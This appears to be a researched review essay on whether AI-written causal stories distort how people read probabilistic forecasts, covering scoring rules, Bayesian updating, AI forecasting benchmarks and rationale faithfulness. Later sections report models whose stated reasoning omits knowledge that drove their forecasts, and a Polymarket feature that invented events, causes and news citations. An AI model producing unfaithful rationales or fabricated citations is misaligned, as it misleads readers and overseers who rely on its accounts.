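# Do machine-written causal stories distort how people read probabilistic forecasts?

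## When does a story distort a forecast, and when does it inform the reader?

A probabilistic forecast gives the likelihood of a future event as a number, such as 30%. Weather forecasters were experimenting with such forecasts in the first half of the twentieth century, and people now make them about elections, wars, company failures and new technology. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make them too, and can write out reasons as easily as they give the number. These written reasons are the forecast's rationale. They may include past frequencies, opposing arguments, or a causal story, which describes the chain of causes that would lead to the outcome.

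Decades of experiments suggest that people judge an outcome more likely after they explain it or imagine how it could happen. This is called the explanation effect. It is much less clear whether the effect also occurs when people only read an explanation, especially one written by a machine. Hardly anyone has tested this directly by showing people the same probability with and without a machine-written story. Readers can also learn something true from a story and should then change their minds, so researchers need to know how a sensible reader would respond before they can call a change a distortion.

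### A 30% forecast and its score

In an invented example, an airline is short of cash, and a forecaster puts the chance that it will stop flying before the end of the year at 30%. In the past, 20% of airlines in similar trouble stopped flying within the year. That 20% is the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The forecaster went above it because of the airline's fuel bill and a loan that its main lender has not agreed to renew. The focal outcome is the outcome that the question is about, here that the airline stops flying.

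Judging whether 30% was right takes a long record of forecasts, not one airline's outcome. A forecaster is calibrated when the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The highest forecasts were poorly calibrated, since it rained only half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more.

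The same paper introduced what is now called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If the airline stops flying, a forecast of 30% scores 0.7², or 0.49. If it survives, the forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09. With a calibrated forecast, the first outcome happens three times in ten, so the expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. That is double 0.21 only because Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain.

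Write *p* for the true frequency and *q* for the number the reader ends up with. The expected score is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Nobody can avoid the first term without knowing more about the airline. The second term is the penalty for using a number other than *p*, and it grows with the square of the distance from *p*. Someone who ignored the forecaster and used the base rate of 20% would expect 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. We can therefore measure, in the same units, the effect of any change a story makes to the reader's number.

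### When a story counts as evidence

Suppose the 30% forecast comes with a story in which fuel prices rise in the summer, the lender refuses to renew the loan, talks with a buyer collapse, and the regulator withdraws the airline's licence. Should the story change the reader's estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new information, is simplest in odds. A chance of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. As *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) sets out the rule, the odds after the new information equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the information if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. A story should therefore raise a reader's estimate that the airline will fail only if a story this good is more likely to be available when the airline will fail than when it will survive.

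A convincing story may well be evidence when it comes from a reporter who follows the industry and writes up what she finds. Suppose she can write a convincing account of collapse for 60% of the airlines that go on to fail and for 30% of those that survive. Her story then has a likelihood ratio of 2. A writer who can argue well for either outcome on demand might produce such an account for 95% of the failures and 90% of the survivors. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a reader who starts at 30% should move only to 31%. A language model that will write a persuasive account of the airline's collapse for one user and of its recovery for the next is much closer to the second writer. The essay *The Bottom Line* draws the same contrast between a curious inquirer, who would have written a different conclusion had the evidence been different, and a hired arguer, whose conclusion depends only on which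 client paid more.

The wording of a claim does not fix its likelihood ratio. The AI-safety writer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? It depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

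- If the speaker picked those three flips beforehand and would have reported them whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds and the answer is 89%.
- If the speaker was going to name three heads whenever there were three to name, the answer is about 59%.
- If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the answer is about 6%.

A language model asked to "explain how the airline could fail" is in roughly the same position as the speaker who was always going to name three heads.

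A selected argument can still be informative. If the story says that the airline missed a bond payment last week, and the reader confirms it, the missed payment has its own likelihood ratio, whoever mentioned it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. The reader should raise their probability if the case is stronger than this writer would have made regardless of the facts, and lower it if a writer who is trying hard makes only a weak case.

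People can discount weak evidence from someone with a known motive, at least in a simple setting. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could show one. Everybody knew which contestant wanted the verdict "longer" and which wanted "shorter". A six-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer" is weak evidence for that verdict. Among the 485 people who expected contestants to show their strongest stick first, weak evidence lowered average belief in the contestant's claim to 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The average for the other 238 stayed at 50.1. These people knew the contestants' motives, though. A language model's story isn't obviously written for one side, and a reader who takes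 it as impartial inquiry has no reason to discount its evidence in this way.

There is also some evidence that people judge explanations by how believable the cause is. In *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015) gave 237 people short reports of made-up studies, such as one on whether coffee causes high blood pressure. Readers gave higher ratings when the cause was believable, but the size of the reported gap between the groups made no difference to their ratings, whether it was large (48% against 13%) or trivial (25% against 22%).

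In their second study, 671 students rated explanations for a single event, such as the draw of a white ball from one of two urns. Urn A was 67% white and urn B all white. If the initial chance of picking urn A was 25%, drawing a white ball lowers it to 18%; if it was 75%, the draw lowers it to 67%. Yet the students rated the less favoured explanation about equally acceptable in the two cases, at 2.93 and 3.20 on a seven-point scale. They neglected the starting frequency, though they did respond to how well an explanation predicted the ball. Each student saw only one version, which makes a base rate easy to overlook, and the task was to explain something that had already happened. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that printing a base rate of 20% beside a vivid story will keep the story from swaying readers.

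### Counting the same evidence twice

In the airline example, the forecaster might already have considered the fuel, the loan, the buyer and the regulator, and raised her forecast from the base rate of 20% to 30% because of them. Suppose a reader starts from her 30%, finds the story convincing, and treats it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The reader's odds then rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46%.

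Events like this one still happen 30% of the time, so the reader's expected Brier score is 0.21 plus the square of 0.16, or about 0.236. Combined in this way, a good forecast and an accurate story have left the reader with a worse expected score than the 0.22 from using the base rate alone.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a weather forecaster whose judgement the listener trusts and who has all of the listener's information and more. He says the listener should adopt her probability. But if the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance without knowing this, the listener should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Similarly, the reader of a rationale should ask whether the forecaster would change her 30% if she read the story. If she would not, the reader should stay at 30%. If the story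 contains a fact that would change her forecast, 46% may be right, and a reader who stays at 30% incurs the same penalty of 0.026 for moving too little.

Philosophers call the underlying relation screening off. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) illustrates it with a detective who has fingerprints from a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they are evidence that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows the suspect was there, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt. In the same way, a number from a trusted forecaster makes the story behind it redundant.

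Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a reader who knows all of an expert's arguments, and can follow and check them, learns very little more from the fact that the expert believes the conclusion. Weatherson argues that the general principle "judgments screen evidence" is false, so one cannot assume that the number always takes precedence over the reasons. But on either view, a reader who relies on the number because of the reasons, and then adjusts for the same reasons again, has counted them twice.

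Few readers trust a forecaster completely, and Elga thinks they rarely should. This is the best argument for publishing rationales. If the rationale gets the airline's debts wrong by a factor of ten, the reader has grounds to trust the 30% less and move back towards 20%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a second argument. A perfectly rational agent who had all the evidence behind a prediction would gain nothing from the prediction or from an explanation of it. Real people often fail to get everything out of the evidence they have, and an explanation may help them do it. A reader who hears "30%" as "it won't happen", and plans as if the chance were 10%, has an expected score of 0.25. A story that brought that reader up to 30% would move them a long way, entirely in the right direction.

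### Chains of steps and overlooked routes

A causal story also has a probability of its own, which is limited by the conjunction rule. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) states the rule that two things together can never be more probable than either alone. The airline story has four steps. If each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. A fifth step, also 80% likely given the earlier ones, lowers that to 33%. Extra detail can make an account more coherent, and people often find the longer version more probable for that reason, but any detail that might be false makes the account less likely to be true.

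The 41% also gives the reader a check on the forecast. An outcome is at least as likely as any one path to it, so a path with a 41% chance cannot lead to an outcome with a 30% chance. A reader who finds each of the four steps 80% likely therefore disagrees with the forecaster, perhaps without noticing. For the 30% to be right, four equally likely steps could each be at most about 74% likely, even if this were the only way for the airline to fail. If this path were half of the total risk, each step would be about 62% likely.

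Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios, which are causal stories about a possible future that don't claim it will happen, stimulate the imagination and can establish that an outcome is feasible. But scenarios can badly mislead people about probability, in part because they make an outcome seem more likely if a single run of likely steps would produce it than if it can happen in many unlikely ways. The airline could survive in many such ways. The lender might extend the loan for six months, fuel might get cheaper, a rival might buy some of the routes, or a government might step in. None of these makes much of a story, but together they have to account for the 70% chance of survival.

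A reader can also be right to raise the estimate when a story describes a path to failure that the forecaster had not considered. Suppose a safety inspection has a 10% chance of grounding the fleet for good, independent of the airline's finances. The airline's chance of avoiding both dangers is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so the probability of failure rises from 30% to 37%. Elga's cloud-seeding case works the same way.

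However, a story justifies departing from the forecast only if it contains something the forecaster didn't know, even if it is new to the reader. A reader who had never considered the regulator's role will learn something from the story, and may feel strongly that the risk is higher than they had thought. If the 30% forecast already accounts for the regulator, that feeling is no reason to go above 30%. Without a forecast, the same reader might be right to raise their own estimate.

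Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable, an error Yudkowsky named the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy." His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance of passing the rest, while prediction markets had him at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to imagine how different the world must be once the early stages have been passed, forget other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities like 95%, so a long enough list of stages will bring any estimate close to zero.

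Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. That seems a fair defence. Breaking an outcome into steps is reasonable as long as one remembers that the product of their probabilities applies to a single path.

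### Four harms, and how an experiment could show them

A story can harm readers by shifting their probability estimate, as it did for the reader who went from 30% to 46%. This harm is the easiest to measure, but a story could also harm a reader whose estimate stays at 30%.

A story may make the reader overconfident. They still put the chance of the airline failing at 30%, but they are surer of that figure than the forecaster's record warrants, and they hardly lower it when the lender renews the loan. The story may also lead the reader to consider fewer alternatives. After reading about the loan, they find it hard to think of other ways the airline could fail, or of how it might survive. That should matter to an airport that has to plan for either outcome, though perhaps not to a passenger with a ticket for December.

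The remaining harm is lost discernment. Discernment means following advice more when it is right than when it is wrong, whereas reliance is how often, or how far, a person follows it. Suppose a reader given only numbers follows 80% of sound forecasts and 40% of unsound ones. When every forecast comes with a fluent story, the same reader follows 95% of sound forecasts and 85% of unsound ones. Reliance has risen, but the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 40 points to 10.

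To test whether a story distorts or informs, an experimenter needs a standard for what the reader should have answered. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that experimenters can attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had the information a rational agent would need to find the best answer. Experimenters must compare responses with that best answer rather than with the outcome, because someone who takes an umbrella after reading the forecast sensibly has made no mistake if the day stays dry. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in people's choices, Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 met this condition in at least one treatment. In the airline case, participants would have to know that the forecaster is calibrated and how the experimenter will score their answers.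 Otherwise, 46% might be a reasonable response to a forecaster of unknown quality.

If only the people who read the story learn about the missed bond payment, they may raise their estimates because of that new information, not because the story distorted their judgment. The comparison group therefore needs the same forecast and the same facts, listed without a causal explanation.

| Harm | What differs between groups | What must stay the same | What would show the harm |
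|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted probability | A causal story, or its facts as a plain list | The 30%, the forecaster's known record, the facts | Answers further from 30% after the story |
| Excess confidence | Story or list | All of that, and the length of the text | More certainty with no more accuracy over many questions, or too small a change when real news arrives |
| Fewer alternatives | Story or list | All of that, plus the alternatives named in the text and the time to answer | Shorter lists of other causes and outcomes, or too little probability on them |
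| Lost discernment | Story or list, on sound and unsound forecasts alike | The mix of sound and unsound forecasts, and how well the texts read | A smaller gap between following sound and unsound forecasts |

Discernment is the hardest of these to test with probabilities. An experimenter can check whether an AI system's yes-or-no answer was right, but a 30% forecast that an airline will fail is not wrong just because the airline fails. To test whether readers can tell sound forecasts from unsound ones, the experimenter has to make some of the numbers unsound on purpose or draw the events from a process whose true frequencies are known. Researchers also disagree about what good reliance is. Hullman and colleagues found that some studies define it as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not, others look for higher trust ratings when the model is correct, and others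 ask people to bet on either their own prediction or the machine's. A story could improve one of these measures and worsen another, so two experiments that both report on "appropriate reliance" may have tested different things.

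## Where do machine-written stories about forecasts come from, and do they match the numbers?

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. The number above a machine-written story will therefore often be a good forecast, but the story may not explain it.

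### How accurate the numbers are

Much of the argument about accuracy concerns ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems on real events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. A comparison of the top system, from Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means a gap of this size would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.14 to 0.16.

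Half of the questions are about data series such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

The institute attached large caveats. Superforecasters last gave it forecasts in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that the results fit parity better than a machine win. Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts, added in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the people in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question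 and revise their answers. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

Another problem with the market questions is that they show entrants a market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price. 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price shown in the question. But Dominus also estimated the score for submitting the older price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. These results don't contradict the institute, because a machine can match superforecasters without either reliably beating the market.

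Metaculus, a forecasting site, sets bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the professionals had beaten the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament in late August.

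Parity on these tests is weaker evidence about other kinds of questions. Alexander reports that about a year ago the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the economy if a certain party wins. Both human and machine forecasters also keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

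### From question to number

Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast gets one answer from one run. Specialised systems do much more before they produce a number, and every extra step makes the number reflect any one line of reasoning less closely.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches for information for up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. These notes help it decide what to look up next. The run ends when the model submits a final probability.

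The system then repeats the whole process, because different searches turn up different evidence. Murphy's default is five independent runs on each question. The system averages the results, either directly or in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes ln(3/7) = −0.85 and 70% becomes +0.85. Averaging in log-odds gives more weight to runs that end close to 0% or 100%.

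Some systems then recalibrate the average. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models hedge towards 50%. When the true probability of an event is 85%, a model may well give 60%. Their system corrects for this with Platt scaling, a formula whose two constants come from past forecasts and their outcomes:

published log-odds = *a* × average log-odds + *b*.

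If *a* is above 1 and *b* is zero, the formula pushes every forecast away from 50%.

Suppose we apply a system of this kind to the airline that is short of cash. The figures are invented, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.

| Step | Chance that the airline stops flying |
|---|---|
| Five independent runs | 15%, 20%, 22%, 60%, 75% |
| Plain average | 38% |
| Average in log-odds | 36% |
| After recalibration | 30% |

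In three of the runs the airline will probably survive, and in two it will probably collapse. No run ended at 30%, and the closest ended at 22%. If the system publishes that run's reasoning, the reader gets a story about a lender who is likely to be patient, under a number that is higher than the story supports. A site that wanted a more dramatic story could print the one from the 75% run under the same 30%. The final drop from 36% to 30% comes from a correction for how language models behave in general, not from any argument about airlines.

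One of Murphy's test questions shows a split of this sort. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed. The five runs averaged 57%. In one run, the model's reasoning included the fact that the site used fixed map images, which somebody would have to redraw, and its final forecast was 28%. The other four runs left this out and averaged about 64%. The site did not make the change in time. An honest explanation of the 57% would have to report that only one of the five runs took the fixed maps into account, and a single continuous argument can't do that.

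The forecast moved erratically even in the run that ended at 28%. It began at 50%, fell to 5% after one search, jumped to 65% when the model found the presidential order, stayed there for seven steps, and dropped to 28% only when the model submitted its answer. The model made that last drop after combining two concerns from earlier in the run, and Murphy found no new search result behind it.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard questions to measure how often repeated runs disagree. On 38% of the questions, the answers fell on both sides of 50%. They had picked questions on which an earlier model was inaccurate or inconsistent, so runs should disagree less often on ordinary questions. The runs were also fairly close on average, with a standard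 deviation of eight points. But a rationale for "probably yes" reads very differently from one for "probably no", even if the forecasts are 54% and 46%.

Designers accept this because averaging improves accuracy. On 1,367 questions, Liptay and colleagues averaged two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with one each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and got a Brier score of 0.125, against 0.130 for the best of the four alone. A system with further corrections reached 0.119. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the strongest combinations come from accurate models whose predictions differ, and that many leading models are too alike to add much to each other. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), too, a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the rest.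 If that is right, the most accurate forecasts will tend to come from combining lines of reasoning that disagree, and those are the forecasts a single story fits worst.

The Bridgewater system turns many runs into one rationale with a supervisor, another language-model run that reads the reasoning from all the others, looks for disagreements, runs its own searches to settle them, and gives a number. The result could be a fair synthesis, but Platt scaling then changes the number after the reasoning is finished. Alur and colleagues also found that a model that only reads the forecasts and combines them does worse than a plain average, because it gives too much weight to outliers. Murphy found in early tests that the supervisor method also did worse than averaging. A designer who cares most about accuracy may well use the average and have a model write the explanation afterwards.

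Such explanations can read well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, shows FutureSearch's answer to whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of credits, the system gave 7% and cited 212 sources. Its explanation described "a tough conjunctive chain of requirements". More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable leaves little room for trials and approval, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays, and the country doesn't routinely count colds. The list is sensible, but it gives no probability for any step, so readers can't multiply the probabilities or see why the answer is 7% rather than 3% or 12%. The number may still be sound, since Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

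In some cases the number comes largely from someone else's forecast. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price in the question. Dominus gives their typical scores as 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus warns that a forecast can resemble a price without being copied from it, and outside companies don't publish what information their systems had.

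A rationale can disclose that a forecast relies on market data. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, in which the system wrote in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." If the rationale had discussed inflation and employment instead, a reader would have taken the same number for independent analysis.

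### Does the stated reasoning report what produced the number?

Even when a single model run supplies both the number and the reasons, those reasons may not be what produced the number. Researchers call a rationale "faithful" when it describes what actually produced the number.

Nobody can check faithfulness directly, since a full account of how a language model reached its answer would involve an enormous list of internal values. *RFEval* (2026) offers a substitute test that needs only the model's text. The reasoning must agree with the answer, and it must also affect what follows, so when an experimenter inserts a contrary argument, the later reasoning or the answer must change. If the experimenter inserts an argument that the airline's lender will certainly renew the loan, and the model continues as before to the same 30%, its own reasoning about the loan probably didn't affect the forecast.

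*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on forecasts. They gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest resolved later. If the models could set their knowledge aside, they should have done equally well on both groups. They did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

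Yet about 98% to 99% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. Models trained specifically in step-by-step reasoning made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger gap in Brier score, 0.097 against 0.067.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2 could have seen in training and GPT-5.1 could not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. A forecast can therefore draw on knowledge that its rationale leaves out, and even a careful reader could not tell. The experiment doesn't show how common this is in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues had told the models to leave the knowledge out, and a system that forecasts next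 year's events has no known answer to leave out. *AI forecasting in 2026* also gives information leaks as its reason for distrusting older claims that AI matched superforecasters, which came from tests on events that had already happened.

Work on other tasks gives some reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to tie their explanations to claims that a program could verify. In a coding task, the claims matched the program's results 98.6% of the time, but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms. Checking the claims one by one would not have revealed this mismatch.

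*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers also tended to be more uncertain. It measured how unsettled a model was about which answer to give, not how uncertain the event itself was. A model might print 30% every time even when the airline's future is very uncertain. The finding therefore doesn't show that rationales for forecasts are especially unfaithful just because forecasts are about uncertain events.

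What a reader can do with a rationale depends a good deal on whether it is faithful. If the rationale is wrong about the airline's debts, that is a reason to distrust the 30% only if the debts went into it. The reader also has to know what evidence the 30% already reflects to avoid counting it twice. If a model wrote the rationale afterwards, or the rationale leaves out what drove the number, the reader can't tell what went into the forecast, so it isn't clear whether to stay at 30% or move.

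### The same question asked two ways

The wording of a question can also change the probability a model gives. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short situations, such as a student about to sit an exam, and asked for the probability of success in one version and the probability of failure in the other. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they averaged 110% for GPT-5.4, about 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen of the models were over 100% and two were under.

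Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism and a total below it pessimism. These labels are doubtful. Their score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

which stays the same if the two answers change places. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a gloomier model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. Their own opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15 and would count as pessimism. They do split the score into a success part and a failure part, which can separate these cases, but the headline figures can't. A positive score shows that the two answers are too high between them. An optimistic model would produce that, and so would one that favours whichever outcome the question happens to name.

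The inconsistency matters more to a reader than what it is called. A model whose probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 110% might give the airline a 35% chance of stopping when asked whether it will stop, and a 75% chance of carrying on when asked whether it will carry on. The second answer implies a 25% chance of stopping. The rationale for 35% would presumably focus on the loan, and the one for 25% on the lender's interest in keeping a customer in business. These rationales are a guess, because Cho and Koshiyama collected numbers but no stories.

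Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence to each situation. For a startup, they added either "The founder has 10 years of industry experience" or a statement that the founder had never worked at a startup. Across the situations, the gap between estimates with the favourable and unfavourable sentences was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. They call this narrative susceptibility, but a founder's experience is evidence, and a sensible forecaster would also change their estimate. The situations are invented and have no true answer, so nobody can say how much of the gap was excessive.

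When a situation included the relevant rate, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", every model repeated the rate and the inconsistency vanished. This mainly shows that models can copy a figure from the question, but it also suggests that a system that starts from a base rate or a market price is less likely to go wrong. A warning about optimism bias helped much less, lowering GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points. Averaging wouldn't fix the problem either if every run starts from the same wording, since the runs would share the same bias. Cho and Koshiyama ran each item five to ten times and still found the bias. A system could ask both versions of a question and compare the answers with little extra work.

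### Where readers meet these stories

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes one of the more careful displays. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets probabilities from experts and Metaculus users beside those from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and includes each company's rationales with only the formatting changed. Readers can see which system each rationale came from, but they still have to trust that it matches the probability.

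They also have to check the dates, which the site gives. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts' deadline was 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August. Someone who notices that Mantic and Metaculus disagree may look for the reason in Mantic's rationale, when they disagree because of the eight weeks of news between them.

On the betting site Polymarket, traders set the price with their own money. Further down the page, a feature called Market Context shows a timeline of AI-written news items, each with an explanation of how the price moved. Unless the language model has information about why people traded, its explanations can't be reports of what produced the price.

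CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports an audit by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The centre downloaded every timeline from the 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake, more than 65,000 entries in total. It sent the Associated Press 353 web addresses that the timelines had cited as AP stories, and a spokesperson confirmed that none were authentic. Almost a third of the markets with timeline entries had false AP links. The errors were most common in election markets.

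Some entries described events that never happened. One announced that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. Another, six weeks later, reported that a fundraising shortfall had caused her price to fall by 40 percent. According to the timelines, Pete Buttigieg had left the race in March 2026, and Josh Shapiro had lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and won it that September. The price movements in these entries came from real people's trades, so the model had invented causes for real changes in the forecast.

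Other citations led to the wrong place. A link labelled Reuters went to a local sports radio station. On 23 May, a timeline cited the *Financial Times* for a report of a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link went to Pravda Trump, a site in a known pro-Russian network. The real *Financial Times* article described the two countries as "edging closer" to an agreement, with President Trump putting the odds at 50/50. Sites from that network appeared more than a thousand times in the timelines, and dozens of the links were labelled with the names of other news organisations.

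Polymarket labels the text as an experimental AI-generated summary that is not trading advice, and in its terms it asks users to agree that they are not relying on any information on the site. It did not answer the centre's detailed questions. The search results came from a company called Linkup, but the centre couldn't establish whether Linkup or Polymarket generated the summaries.

The audit gives no overall error rate. The figure of 353 covers only the false AP addresses, and the centre found several other sorts of error, so dividing 353 by 65,000, which gives about half a percent, does not show what share of the entries were bad.

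### False facts and the effect of a story

Most of what the Tow Center found is false news, which would mislead people in any format. Someone who believes a false report that Ocasio-Cortez has entered the race should reasonably raise their estimate of her chances, and would do the same if they read it in a bare list of headlines. The audit also examined only the texts, so it can't show whether they led anyone to change their mind or place a bet.

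The explanations of price moves are more relevant to this report's question. Even if the event in an entry happened and the price fell that day, the phrase "causing his market price to tumble" adds a claim that nobody has checked. The price might have fallen because one large trader sold to raise cash. A reader who accepts the explanation may come to see the price as a constant response to the news, and expect the next bad headline to push it down again. Correcting every link on the page would not change that impression.

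A causal story can also mislead when everything in it is true. In October 2025 the union of Nigeria's university lecturers began a two-week warning strike, and Liptay and colleagues asked their systems whether it would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 72% in one run and 75% in another. Its main evidence was the union's plan to move from an ultimatum to a warning strike to an indefinite one, and the union president's threat that the next phase "will be total". FutureSearch's best system gave 30%. Its reasons were that talks had made progress on five of the seven demands, and that the union usually waits a few weeks after suspending a warning strike before escalating. The union suspended the warning strike, signed an agreement in December, and never called the bigger strike.

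One outcome can't prove that 72% was too high, but the expert forecasters who reviewed the case judged that the model had made a serious reasoning error. The ultimatum, the warning strike and the threat were all real. But at the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike, and the model treated that decision as already made.

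## Does explaining an outcome make people think it likelier?

In the earliest experiments on the explanation effect, people wrote the causal story themselves. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a particular event, such as suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in a patient's life. Hirt and Markman (1995) report in *Multiple Explanation* that people who had explained an event then thought it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical and had learned nothing new about the patient.

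*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested predictions about real events. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford win did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. The good-season group was more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches that end the season. But imagining a good season had no such effect on predictions of the team's record, even though teams earn bowl invitations by winning games.

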